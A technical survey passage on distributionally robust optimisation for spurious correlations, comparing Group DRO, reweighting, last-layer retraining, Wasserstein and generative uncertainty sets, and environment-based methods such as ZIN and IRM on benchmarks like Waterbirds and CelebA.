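Zhai, Dan and colleagues explain this failure mathematically in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). They study every algorithm that repeatedly lowers a weighted average of the training losses, including those whose weights change during training. This class includes ERM, fixed group weights, Group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

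The argument is simplest for a linear model f(x) = θ·x with squared error and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights q_i affect only the size of these multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable from the starting point fits all the examples. Every algorithm in the class that brings the training error to zero must end at those parameters, so the weights affect only the path and speed of training.

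Zhai and colleagues trained models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO. All three methods converged to the same parameters.

The result also holds approximately for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the weights on the training examples converge to positive values, the difference between the final outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero as the networks get wider. In classification with the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. This direction doesn't depend on the example weights either.

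The theory also limits what regularisation can change. For wide networks trained with squared error, if the training loss still falls below ε despite the penalty, the regularised model's outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that vanishes as width grows. So a penalty helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the experiments on CelebA. In the test with six digits, all three methods reached the same solution under a weak penalty and different solutions when the penalty was 100 times stronger.

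These theorems describe linear or extremely wide networks trained for an unlimited time. Ordinary networks can behave differently. Under standard training on Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy and ERM reached 60.0%, although both classified every training image correctly. The theorems don't cover early stopping, which gave some of the best results in the table. Zhai and colleagues point out that studies of more realistic applications found little improvement over ERM even with early stopping.

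One suggested remedy is to collect more data or start from a better pretrained network, since the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. Another is to change the loss so that it requires larger margins for smaller groups, or so that it falls more slowly for confident correct predictions. The slower-falling loss makes the limiting direction of a linear classifier depend on the weights again.

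### Group DRO as training on reweighted data

When a network can't fit all its training data, the group weights do matter, which raises the question of whether an adversary is needed to find them. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that every local minimum of a DRO problem over finitely many groups is a stationary point of the ordinary expected loss on some fixed mixture of those groups. If no mixture of the groups' gradients were zero, some small change to the parameters would lower the loss in every group at once. That change would also lower the worst-group loss, so the model couldn't have been at a local minimum.

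With a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum, so a developer who knew the right mixture of groups could solve the DRO problem by training on that mixture with ERM. But Sagawa and colleagues note that finding the mixture generally requires solving the DRO problem first, so giving every group equal weight is only a guess at the right mixture.

The equivalence can fail when the loss isn't convex, as with neural networks. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w and two groups, whose losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), each plus a very small multiple of w². The worst-group loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are about 0.76. The loss on an equal mixture of the groups is stationary there, but at a local maximum, so gradient descent on the mixture would move away from w = 0, lowering the loss in one group and raising it to about 1 in the other. Słowik and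 Bottou believe this rarely happens in large networks, because the loss surface along typical training paths is flat or curves upwards, but they say more evidence is needed.

Their other concern is that worst-group loss treats all groups as equally difficult. They write the objective more generally as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big[R_g(\theta)-r_g\big],$$

where r_g is a calibration term for group g. Setting every r_g to zero gives Group DRO. Setting it to the lowest risk that any available model achieves in the group gives minimax regret. The adjustment by Sagawa and colleagues corresponds to r_g = −C/√n_g.

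These terms can determine the result. Słowik and Bottou show that a model that minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups, even locally, is also a local minimum of a DRO problem whose calibration terms are the model's own group losses. An ERM model therefore counts as robust under some choice of r_g, and the worst-case objective alone doesn't determine which choice is right. In their simulation with a linear classifier, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO without calibration classified 83% and 82% correctly. A developer who considers the 14-point drop in majority accuracy too large could change the calibration terms, but would have to justify the new ones.

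### Simpler ways to use the groups

A developer who knows the groups can balance them without an adversary by giving examples from small groups more weight, sampling them more often, or discarding examples from large groups. In the four-group example, weighting the groups equally gives the background classifier an error of 50% and the shape classifier an error of 10%, so balancing favors the shape classifier, as Group DRO does.

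Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), applies balancing only to the network's final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues observed, as recounted in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), that a network trained by ERM often learns to detect the features that matter, such as the bird's shape, but its final layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones. DFR therefore trains the whole network by ERM, then retrains only the final layer on a small set of data in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold.

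The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) in four studies. In *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, Shen and Zhao (2025) tested two forms of balancing, and the table shows the better one in each row. Their digits come in ten colours, and the colour matches the label on 98% of the training images. The row for Tan and colleagues is an average over three text datasets.

| Study | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Balancing | DFR |
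|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | 63.7 | 91.4 | 88.0 | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues | CelebA | 47.8 | 88.9 | 83.3 | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues | MultiNLI | 66.4 | 77.7 | 64.8 | – |
| Shen and Zhao | Waterbirds | 67.8 | 83.6 | 81.2 | – |
| Shen and Zhao | CivilComments | 48.2 | 56.5 | 62.2 | – |
| Shen and Zhao | Coloured digits | 56.8 | 40.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Jo and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.6 | – | 90.2 |
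| Jo and colleagues | CelebA | 47.7 | 89.3 | – | 80.7 |
| Jo and colleagues | Coloured MNIST | 3.4 | 73.1 | – | 59.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Three text datasets | 57 | 57 | 65 | 60 |

On Waterbirds, the simpler methods came within a few points of Group DRO, and DFR had a higher average accuracy than Group DRO (97.0% compared with 92.7%). Group DRO's lead was larger on CelebA and largest on MultiNLI, where balancing did worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Unlike methods with fixed weights, Group DRO can reduce a group's weight once the model does well on it.

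Shen and Zhao report results that favour balancing, but they selected models by average validation accuracy, which puts Group DRO at a disadvantage because it is meant to trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy. However, they selected the balancing methods' models the same way, and those methods beat Group DRO by about 50 points on the coloured digits. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 possible groups, most of them tiny, so estimates of which group is worst may have been very noisy.

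Tan and colleagues studied hospital notes and hate speech, each from two sources. In the training data, one label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the researchers reversed this in the test data. Discarding data to balance the sources and labels worked best, and Group DRO did no better than ERM. But the groups used to compute worst-group accuracy probably did not cross source with label. Worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the proportions in the test data, whereas accuracy within crossed groups should stay about the same when only their proportions change. If Group DRO also used the sources alone as groups, it had the same handicap as it would on bird photos grouped only by background.

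The choice of groups seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. When Shen and Zhao withheld the spurious attribute, resampling could balance only the labels, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.7% to 64.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.0% to 65.0% on the coloured digits. On CivilComments, however, it rose from 62.2% to 68.9%.

The theory of Zhai and colleagues implies one advantage of discarding data over reweighting it. A large network eventually fits every example in its training set, whether upweighted or downweighted, so the weights lose their influence. The network never has to fit discarded examples, so removing them can change its final solution. The share of data lost depends on how skewed the dataset is. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a balanced sample could keep about 40% of the training data. In Waterbirds it would keep 224 of the 4,795 images, which is a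 good reason to retrain only the last layer on the balanced sample and train the rest of the network on the full dataset.

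## Sets that contain examples not in the training data

Group DRO can change the proportion of waterbirds on land, but not what they look like. If every waterbird on land in the training set is a duck and those in the test set are gulls, no mixture of the training groups matches the test distribution. A Wasserstein ball can include the test distribution because its adversary can alter the examples themselves.

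### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance measures how much it costs to rearrange one distribution into another. A transport plan γ lists how much probability moves from each example z to each new position z′, and a cost function c(z, z′) gives the price per unit moved. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns p into q:

$$W(q,p)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

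The ball contains every distribution q whose distance from p is at most the radius ε. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) centred the ball on the distribution that gives each training example equal probability.

Suppose a training set has one landbird with a 2 cm beak and one waterbird with a 6 cm beak, each with probability ½. A classifier predicts "waterbird" for beaks of 4 cm or more. Let the distance between two examples be the difference in beak length, or infinity if their labels differ. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move half of the landbird's probability from 2 cm to 4 cm, since ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The worst-case error is 25%, all from landbirds with a beak length not seen in training. If the adversary could only reweight the two original birds, the error would be 0 at every radius.

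The worst-case distribution here puts all its probability on three beak lengths, although beak lengths in a real population vary continuously. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) points out that the worst-case distribution is discrete whenever the ball is centred on a finite sample, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the ball protects against the right distributions.

Optimizing over a Wasserstein ball is also harder than optimizing over a divergence ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that under mild assumptions the worst-case problem becomes a finite convex program, in many cases a linear one. But neural networks don't have convex losses, so training them over a Wasserstein ball requires approximations.

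One approximation uses adversarial examples, which are training examples altered slightly to make a model fail. The connection is exact for a version of the distance that limits the longest move instead of the average one. If no probability may move further than ε, the adversary's best strategy is to alter each example separately, as far as the limit allows:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(q,p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\Big[\sup_{c(z,z')\le\varepsilon}\ell(z')\Big].$$

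Training on the worst small alteration of each example is therefore DRO over this ball. The two limits can give very different results. In the beak example, limiting every move to 0.5 cm, or to any distance below 2 cm, causes no errors. Just above 2 cm, both birds can cross the threshold and the error rises to 100%.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

The shape of a Wasserstein ball depends on the cost function. For photos, the simplest choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, but this distance can be small for implausible changes and large for plausible ones.

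Suppose each photo in the four-group example has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The bird covers 2,000 pixels and the background 8,000, and replacing either part changes each of its pixels by 0.5. Replacing the background then moves the photo a Euclidean distance of √(8,000 × 0.5²), or about 44.7, and replacing the bird moves it about 22.4. Suppose also that labels stay fixed and that the adversary must replace the background to fool the background classifier and the bird to fool the shape classifier.

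| | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in training | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of causing an error in one photo | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Worst-case error, radius 10 | 27.4% | 54.7% |
| Worst-case error, radius 20.1 | 50% | 100% |

A radius of 20.1 is just large enough to raise the share of mismatched photos from 5% to 50%, the shift the developer is worried about. But the same radius also allows replacing the bird in 90% of the photos, so the ball contains distributions in which gulls are labelled "landbird". The background classifier has the lower worst-case error at every radius until both classifiers reach 100%, because the bird is smaller than the background, so replacing it uses less of the radius.

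Real networks are usually easier to fool than this. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves a photo a distance of only 10, and the adversary can tailor the changes to the network. A ball with a small radius may therefore contain many faintly altered photos but hardly any with new backgrounds.

Michel (2021) notes in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that there is no clear way to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, and therefore no straightforward way to measure the distance between two collections of sentences.

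### Following the geometry of the data

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that Wasserstein balls contain unrealistic distributions because they let probability move in straight lines between examples. A straight line between two photos passes through blends of the two that a camera would not normally produce. In their view, realistic data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and probability should move only along that surface. They similarly object that the Pearson divergence ignores how different two examples are when weight shifts between them.

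Their method links every training example to its k nearest neighbours and lets probability flow only along these links. The uncertainty set contains the distributions that such flows can reach within a given cost. Since every flow ends at a training example, these distributions only reweight the training examples and add no new ones.

In each round of training, the algorithm first lets the weights pᵢ flow towards higher losses:

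$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\big[(\ell_i-\ell_j)+\beta(\log p_j-\log p_i)\big].$$

The sum covers the neighbours of example i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, and κᵢⱼ is the current weight of whichever of the two is losing probability. The term with the small constant β spreads the weights out. After a fixed number of flow steps, the algorithm updates the model on the weighted loss. The developer sets the number of steps instead of the radius, so the size of the set is known only indirectly.

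Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression data with a spurious feature. The feature had a strong positive link with the target in 95% of the 10,000 training points and had a weaker negative link in the other 5%. In the test data, the link was strongly negative. In a second version, the researchers corrupted the targets of 20 training points. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

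| Method | Training majority | Test, clean training data | Test, 20 corrupted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pearson ball | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Neighbour graph | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The ordinary Wasserstein ball made almost no difference, and 20 bad targets removed most of the benefit of the divergence balls. With the neighbour graph, the model did about equally well on the majority and the test data, but its error on the majority was higher than without the graph.

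Another experiment used a version of coloured MNIST in which colour matched the label on 85% of training images and on none of the test images. Test accuracy was 11.6% for ERM, 33.5% for the Wasserstein ball, 42.0% for the Pearson ball and 69.6% for the neighbour graph. Because of label noise, even a model that read every digit correctly would score only about 80%.

These results depend on the graph separating the subpopulations. When the researchers raised k from 20 to 100 in the regression test, links formed between the majority and the minority, and the test error rose from about 0.5 to 0.68. If all examples are linked to each other and the radius is unlimited, the method becomes DRO with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Photos may be harder to separate than simulated points. In a graph based on pixels, a waterbird on land and a mislabelled landbird on land could both be surrounded by correctly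 labelled landbirds, so the flow would treat them similarly.

### Generative models as the adversary

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, so it offers another way to define which examples are plausible. Michel and colleagues use such a model as the adversary. Their uncertainty set contains the distributions q_ψ that a language model with parameters ψ can represent and whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from p is at most a chosen limit.

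Their method uses the generator only to compute weights, however. A classifier trained directly on generated sentences would learn from nonsense whenever the generator produced some. The researchers therefore trained it on real examples, each weighted by

$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)},$$

where q_ψ₀ is the same generator fitted to the original training data. The divergence limit also excludes anything impossible under p. Like the neighbour graph, the method reweights real examples but ties their weights together, because a generator that makes one sentence more probable tends to do the same for similar sentences.

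At every iteration, the classifier takes a gradient step on its weighted loss, and the generator takes a step towards the training examples weighted by e^(ℓ/τ), the same form of weight that a Kullback-Leibler ball produces. The temperature τ takes the place of a radius. The generator's update replaces the exact worst-case problem with what the researchers call a rather crude approximation, but training on the exact problem was unstable even for a small two-dimensional task.

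The generative adversary was tested on film-review sentences, with "so ," added to the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. Worst-group accuracy was 2.2% for ERM, 28.1% for a Kullback-Leibler ball and 35.0% for the generative adversary, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs. Group DRO with the true groups reached 67.7%. Average accuracy fell from 95.1% with ERM to 84.2% with the generative adversary. On one of two collections of tweets labelled for toxic language, the adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1%, close to Group DRO's 74.5%. On the other, it raised accuracy only from 19.6% to 30.3%, compared with 55.2% for Group DRO.

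The method needed no group labels, even for choosing when to stop training. The researchers saved the adversaries from different stages of training, rejected those too far from the training data, and measured each classifier's validation loss under each of the rest. They kept the classifier whose highest loss was lowest. On the film reviews, stopping at the best average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 0% on the validation data. Michel later dropped the generator and trained a network to produce the weights directly, which gave more reliable results with less tuning.

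Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, do train on generated examples. They mainly use a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise step by step. Its reconstruction loss J(θ) measures how badly it predicts the noise that the training procedure added to real examples. The uncertainty set contains every distribution P_θ that the generator can produce while keeping this loss within a budget:

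$$Q=\{P_\theta : J(\theta)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Wen and Yang prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P_\theta)\le J(\theta)+\text{terms that do not depend on }\theta.$$

This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in a Kullback-Leibler ball. It is infinite if the generator can't produce some example in the training distribution p, but stays finite if the generator also produces examples outside p. The set can therefore contain new examples.

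The bound alone doesn't guarantee that those examples are realistic. A distribution that draws half its examples from p and half from anything else has a divergence of at most log 2, about 0.69. If the new examples are realistic, it is because the generator has learned to produce realistic data and the adversary changes it only a little.

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop adjusts the generator to raise the predictor's loss, using a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-loss samples more probable. It also applies a penalty that grows while the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget and shrinks otherwise. The outer loop draws a new dataset from the adjusted generator and trains the predictor on it.

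Wen and Yang's main test was forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity. They trained on California data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on earlier years and on data from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The mean squared error averaged 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0342 for a Wasserstein ball, 0.0288 for a Kullback-Leibler ball and 0.0163 for the generative set. Fine-tuning on generated data without an adversary gave 0.0271, so roughly three fifths of the improvement over ordinary training may have come from the extra data. The full method took 1,897 seconds to train, compared with 143 for ordinary training.

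A smaller image test used a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. With this method, a very small classifier trained on MNIST digits correctly classified 71.8% of digits from the US Postal Service, compared with 60.2% with ordinary training.

Neither test involved a known spurious correlation. A generator trained on Waterbirds would learn to put most waterbirds on water, and the adversary would have to use part of its budget to undo that correlation. Wen and Yang also show that if the generator can only approximate the possible test distributions, the error in finding the worst case can grow in proportion to the approximation error. The budget is a radius that has to be chosen, and they tuned it on validation data. They found that a small radius kept the generator too close to the training data, while a large one made the predictor guard against irrelevant distributions.

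### A Wasserstein ball inside each group

Jo and colleagues, in their work on hierarchical ambiguity sets, combine group mixtures with Wasserstein balls. They argue that the groups most in need of protection are also the ones whose training data are least representative, since 56 photos can't show every kind of waterbird on land. Their adversary may mix the groups in any proportions, as in Group DRO, and may also alter the data within each group:

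$$Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g Q_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Big\}.$$

They keep labels fixed and measure distance in the network's features, which are the numbers z(x) that its second-to-last layer produces for a photo x. Two photos are close if the network represents them similarly, even if few of their pixels match.

The radius for each group is

$$\varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

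where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups get larger balls. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about 7.9 times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Solving the worst-case problem exactly would require finding the photos that correspond to the altered features. The researchers instead minimise an upper bound that lets the adversary pick any feature vector within the radius:

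$$\min_\theta\ \max_\beta\ \sum_g\beta_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\ell(z',y)\Big].$$

Some of these vectors may not correspond to any photo. Jo and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, but they haven't proved it for deep networks.

The algorithm adds one operation to Group DRO. Before each update, it moves the drawn example's features one step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back to the edge of the ball if they have left it. The update then uses the loss on the altered features. Group DRO's convergence rate still holds if the loss is convex and the features are fixed, but the features also change during actual training.

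With two classes, the worst alteration lowers an example's margin by ε_g‖w‖, because the last layer is linear. Here w is the difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes. The method is thus Group DRO with a larger safety margin for smaller groups. Sagawa and colleagues had also favoured small groups by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, and Jo and colleagues kept that adjustment as an option when tuning.

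To test robustness within groups, the researchers built their own shifts by changing only the smallest group in each of three datasets:

- In coloured MNIST, they rotated the group's images by 90 degrees at test time.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test.
- In CelebA, no blond man wore glasses in training, and every blond man did in the test. The researchers selected existing photos for this and didn't edit any faces.

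The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Original: Group DRO | Original: hierarchical set | Shifted: Group DRO | Shifted: hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The most striking result is on CelebA, where Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points even though glasses have nothing to do with hair colour. With the hierarchical set, it fell by 18 points, and the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the worst group. With last-layer retraining, it fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the test group is probably small and the exact figures uncertain.

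On Waterbirds, both methods appear to do better after the shift because the researchers corrected the labels of three landbird species that the original dataset mislabels as waterbirds. With the same correction and no shift, Group DRO reached 94.1% and the hierarchical set 95.1%, so the change of species lowered their scores by only one or two points. On the original datasets, the two methods differ only slightly.

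The paper also tests a plain Wasserstein ball around the whole training set, using the same feature distance. The ball's worst-group accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds and CelebA was well below that of the hierarchical set at every radius tested. The paper gives two reasons: a plain ball isn't designed to cover large changes in group proportions, and it has the same radius for large and small groups.

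The effect of a radius ε in feature space depends on the scale of the features, which the network learns. If training doubled every feature and halved the last layer's weights, the predictions would not change, but the same radius would allow only half as large a change in the margin. Penalties on large parameters may limit this rescaling, but the developer still has to tune ε.

Jo and colleagues tuned the radius ε using only the training data. They arranged each group's photos along a line with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other, and held out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other. They chose the ε that gave the highest minority-group accuracy on these held-out photos. Among the waterbirds on land, the birds at one end mostly had long beaks and those at the other mostly had short ones, so the procedure imitates a real kind of variation. But it can only imitate variation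 that the training group contains. In the shifted CelebA, no blond man in the training set wore glasses, so no split of the training data could show how large ε must be to cover blond men with glasses.

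## Why the test distribution is hard to know in advance

A developer who wants to protect blond men with glasses has to suspect that glasses matter before any such photo appears. Every uncertainty set described so far requires this kind of knowledge about the groups, the distance between examples or the radius. The training data can't fully supply it, because the same data are compatible with different test distributions. In practice, developers also lack records, labels and examples that would help.

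### The same data, two deployments

Suppose the developer in the four-group example has trained both classifiers on the 10,000 photos and doesn't know where people will use them. In one possible deployment, backgrounds become random, so half the photos are mismatched. In another, backgrounds match the birds as often as they did in training, but fog hides the birds' shapes and raises the shape classifier's error to, say, 40%.

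| | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5% | 10% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 10% |
| Fog | 5% | 40% |

The training photos are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which classifier to prefer. Group DRO over the four groups selects the shape classifier because its uncertainty set includes random backgrounds but not fog, which changes the photos within each group. This choice is reasonable if the developer knows that birds keep their shapes and that fog is rare at the camera sites, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

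Including both deployments in the uncertainty set doesn't remove the problem. The worst-case error is then 50% for the background classifier and 40% for the shape classifier, so DRO still selects the shape classifier, which makes eight times as many mistakes as the background classifier in fog. If fog raised the shape classifier's error to 55%, DRO would select the background classifier instead, so the choice depends on the developer's guess about how thick the fog will be.

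*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise version of this argument. Its example uses coloured digits from two equally large environments, which are parts of the data collected under different conditions. Two processes could have produced these images. In the first, which is the one behind coloured MNIST, the link between shape and label is stable while the link between colour and label varies. In the second, shape and colour swap roles.

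| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First process, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| First process, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Second process, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Second process, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Both environments pooled, either process | 75% | 85% |

Someone who knows which environment each image came from can see that shape is stable in the first process and colour is stable in the second. Pooling the images removes this difference, because under either process, shape and colour both match the label on 63.75% of images, only colour matches on 21.25%, only shape on 11.25% and neither on 3.75%. More images would give better estimates of these percentages but would not show which process produced the images.

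Lin and colleagues prove that this extends beyond the example. They call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label. For the pooled data from any such process, they show that another process generates the same distribution, but with at least one of the first process's spurious features now invariant.

They also trained networks on data from each process, then tested them on images where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, was given the environments and looked for features on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. Two other methods, EIIL and LfF, had to use a first model's behaviour to infer which examples to focus on.

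| Method | Environments known | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM when shape was the stable feature and far worse when colour was. It succeeded on the usual benchmark, where shape is stable, because an assumption about the first model happened to suit that benchmark. Someone who tested only there could wrongly conclude that EIIL had discovered the right feature from the data.

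### What extra information has to provide

Developers often have some information besides inputs and labels, such as the time or place of each photo. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, ZIN, uses such an auxiliary variable Z to divide the data into K environments. It learns a partition ρ(Z), a selection of features Φ and a classifier ω together:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

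R_k is the loss in environment k, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The bracketed term is large if the separate classifier does much better than the shared one, which happens when the selected features relate to the label differently in different environments. The adversary is optimized to find the partition that makes these differences clearest.

Let H(Y | A) be the lowest loss with which any classifier can predict the label Y from the information A. ZIN provably selects exactly the invariant features X_v under two conditions on Z:

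- No partition based on Z may help to predict the label once the invariant features are known: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ.
- For every spurious feature X_s, some partition must reveal that its link with the label varies: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some ρ and a constant C > 0.

The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough to come close to the lowest possible loss, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding a feature to an unstable one doesn't cancel the penalty. The weight λ must lie in a suitable range. Under closely related assumptions, both conditions are also necessary, because the method drops an invariant feature if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proof covers selecting among separate features or linear combinations of them, but not the general nonlinear features of a deep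 network.

In the four-group example, Z could be the park where the photo was taken. The second condition holds for the background if 2% of photos are mismatched in one park and 8% in another, but fails if the rate is 5% in every park. The first condition fails if one park has almost only waterbirds and the bird's shape leaves some doubt about its type, because knowing the park then helps predict the label.

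On real data, ZIN's accuracy depended a lot on the choice of Z. For one test, Lin and colleagues built a version of CelebA in which the label was smiling and the spurious attribute was gender. Without gender labels, ZIN had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%, no better than ERM, when Z was only whether the person looked young. With seven attributes, including glasses and blond hair, it reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the gender labels. In another test, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. The researchers attribute the gap between location and climate to the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict land cover.

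Known environments aren't enough either if they are too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a model in which each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus Gaussian noise. If the coefficients are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. If they differ, and the differences cover every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

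$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where k of the d dimensions are invariant, |𝓔| is the number of environments and γ measures how far the spurious features shift between them. Halving γ therefore requires four times as much data. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method found from 20% to 100%. Two very different parks may thus be more useful than ten similar ones. Even then, finding the invariant part may take an impractical amount of computation. They construct cases where an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, provided a certain related search problem is hard.

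ZIN and IRM don't help with the fog, because they assume that the link between the invariant features and the label will stay as it was in training. If every park in the training data had clear weather, the link between the bird's shape and its label would look perfectly stable, and we couldn't tell from the data that fog might weaken it.

### Missing records, hidden shortcuts and costly labels

The theory requires a variable that exposes every spurious feature, but this variable is often missing from the records. Srivastava and colleagues give examples from medicine: the law may stop a health insurer from collecting genetic information, privacy concerns may keep ethnicity out of a dataset, and doctors may not know about a patient's drug use.

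A developer may also name one shortcut and miss another. Suppose the photos in the four-group example carry a photographer's logo that matches the type of bird on 95% of the photos in every group. A classifier that reads the logo has a 5% error in all four groups, so Group DRO selects it over the shape classifier, which has a 10% error. If the logos became random, the logo classifier's error would rise to 50%.

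Evidence from language models suggests this worry is realistic. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compares shortcuts that all fit the same training set. Models that pick the answer out of a passage relied most on the answer's position, while multiple-choice models relied most on words that correlate with the correct option. A small share of counterexamples was enough to discourage shortcuts that are easy to learn. For harder ones, such as matching words between question and passage, adjusting that share alone was not enough. An uncertainty set that only changes proportions may have the same limitation.

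Naming more attributes soon produces too many groups. A two-valued label and ten two-valued attributes define 2,048 groups, so 10,000 photos would average fewer than five per group. Someone also has to annotate every photo for each attribute, which Lin and colleagues note can be costly or even impossible.

Collecting more examples of the rare groups is often expensive too. In skin cancer diagnosis, for instance, benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones. Perfect balance may be unnecessary, though. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how accurate the best linear classifier for each training mixture would be on balanced test data, in a model with a label and one other attribute. A balanced mixture gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the mixtures they tried gave at least 91.8%. But a developer still has to know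 the groups to use this result. The calculation also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for its mixture, so it doesn't show how many examples of a rare group are enough.

### Eight minority images

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when several of these obstacles occur together. They used five image-classification tasks, each with a known spurious attribute:

- telling dark from bright squares, with the brightness of the background as the spurious attribute;
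- detecting smiles in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark;
- detecting blond hair in CelebA, with gender;
- detecting breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with each hospital's characteristic colouring;
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size.

Each of the first four tasks had two datasets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the attribute matched the label on 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the attribute was skewed in only one class. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The ninth dataset had 1,507 follicle images with a natural imbalance. The test sets had many more minority images, except for the follicle data.

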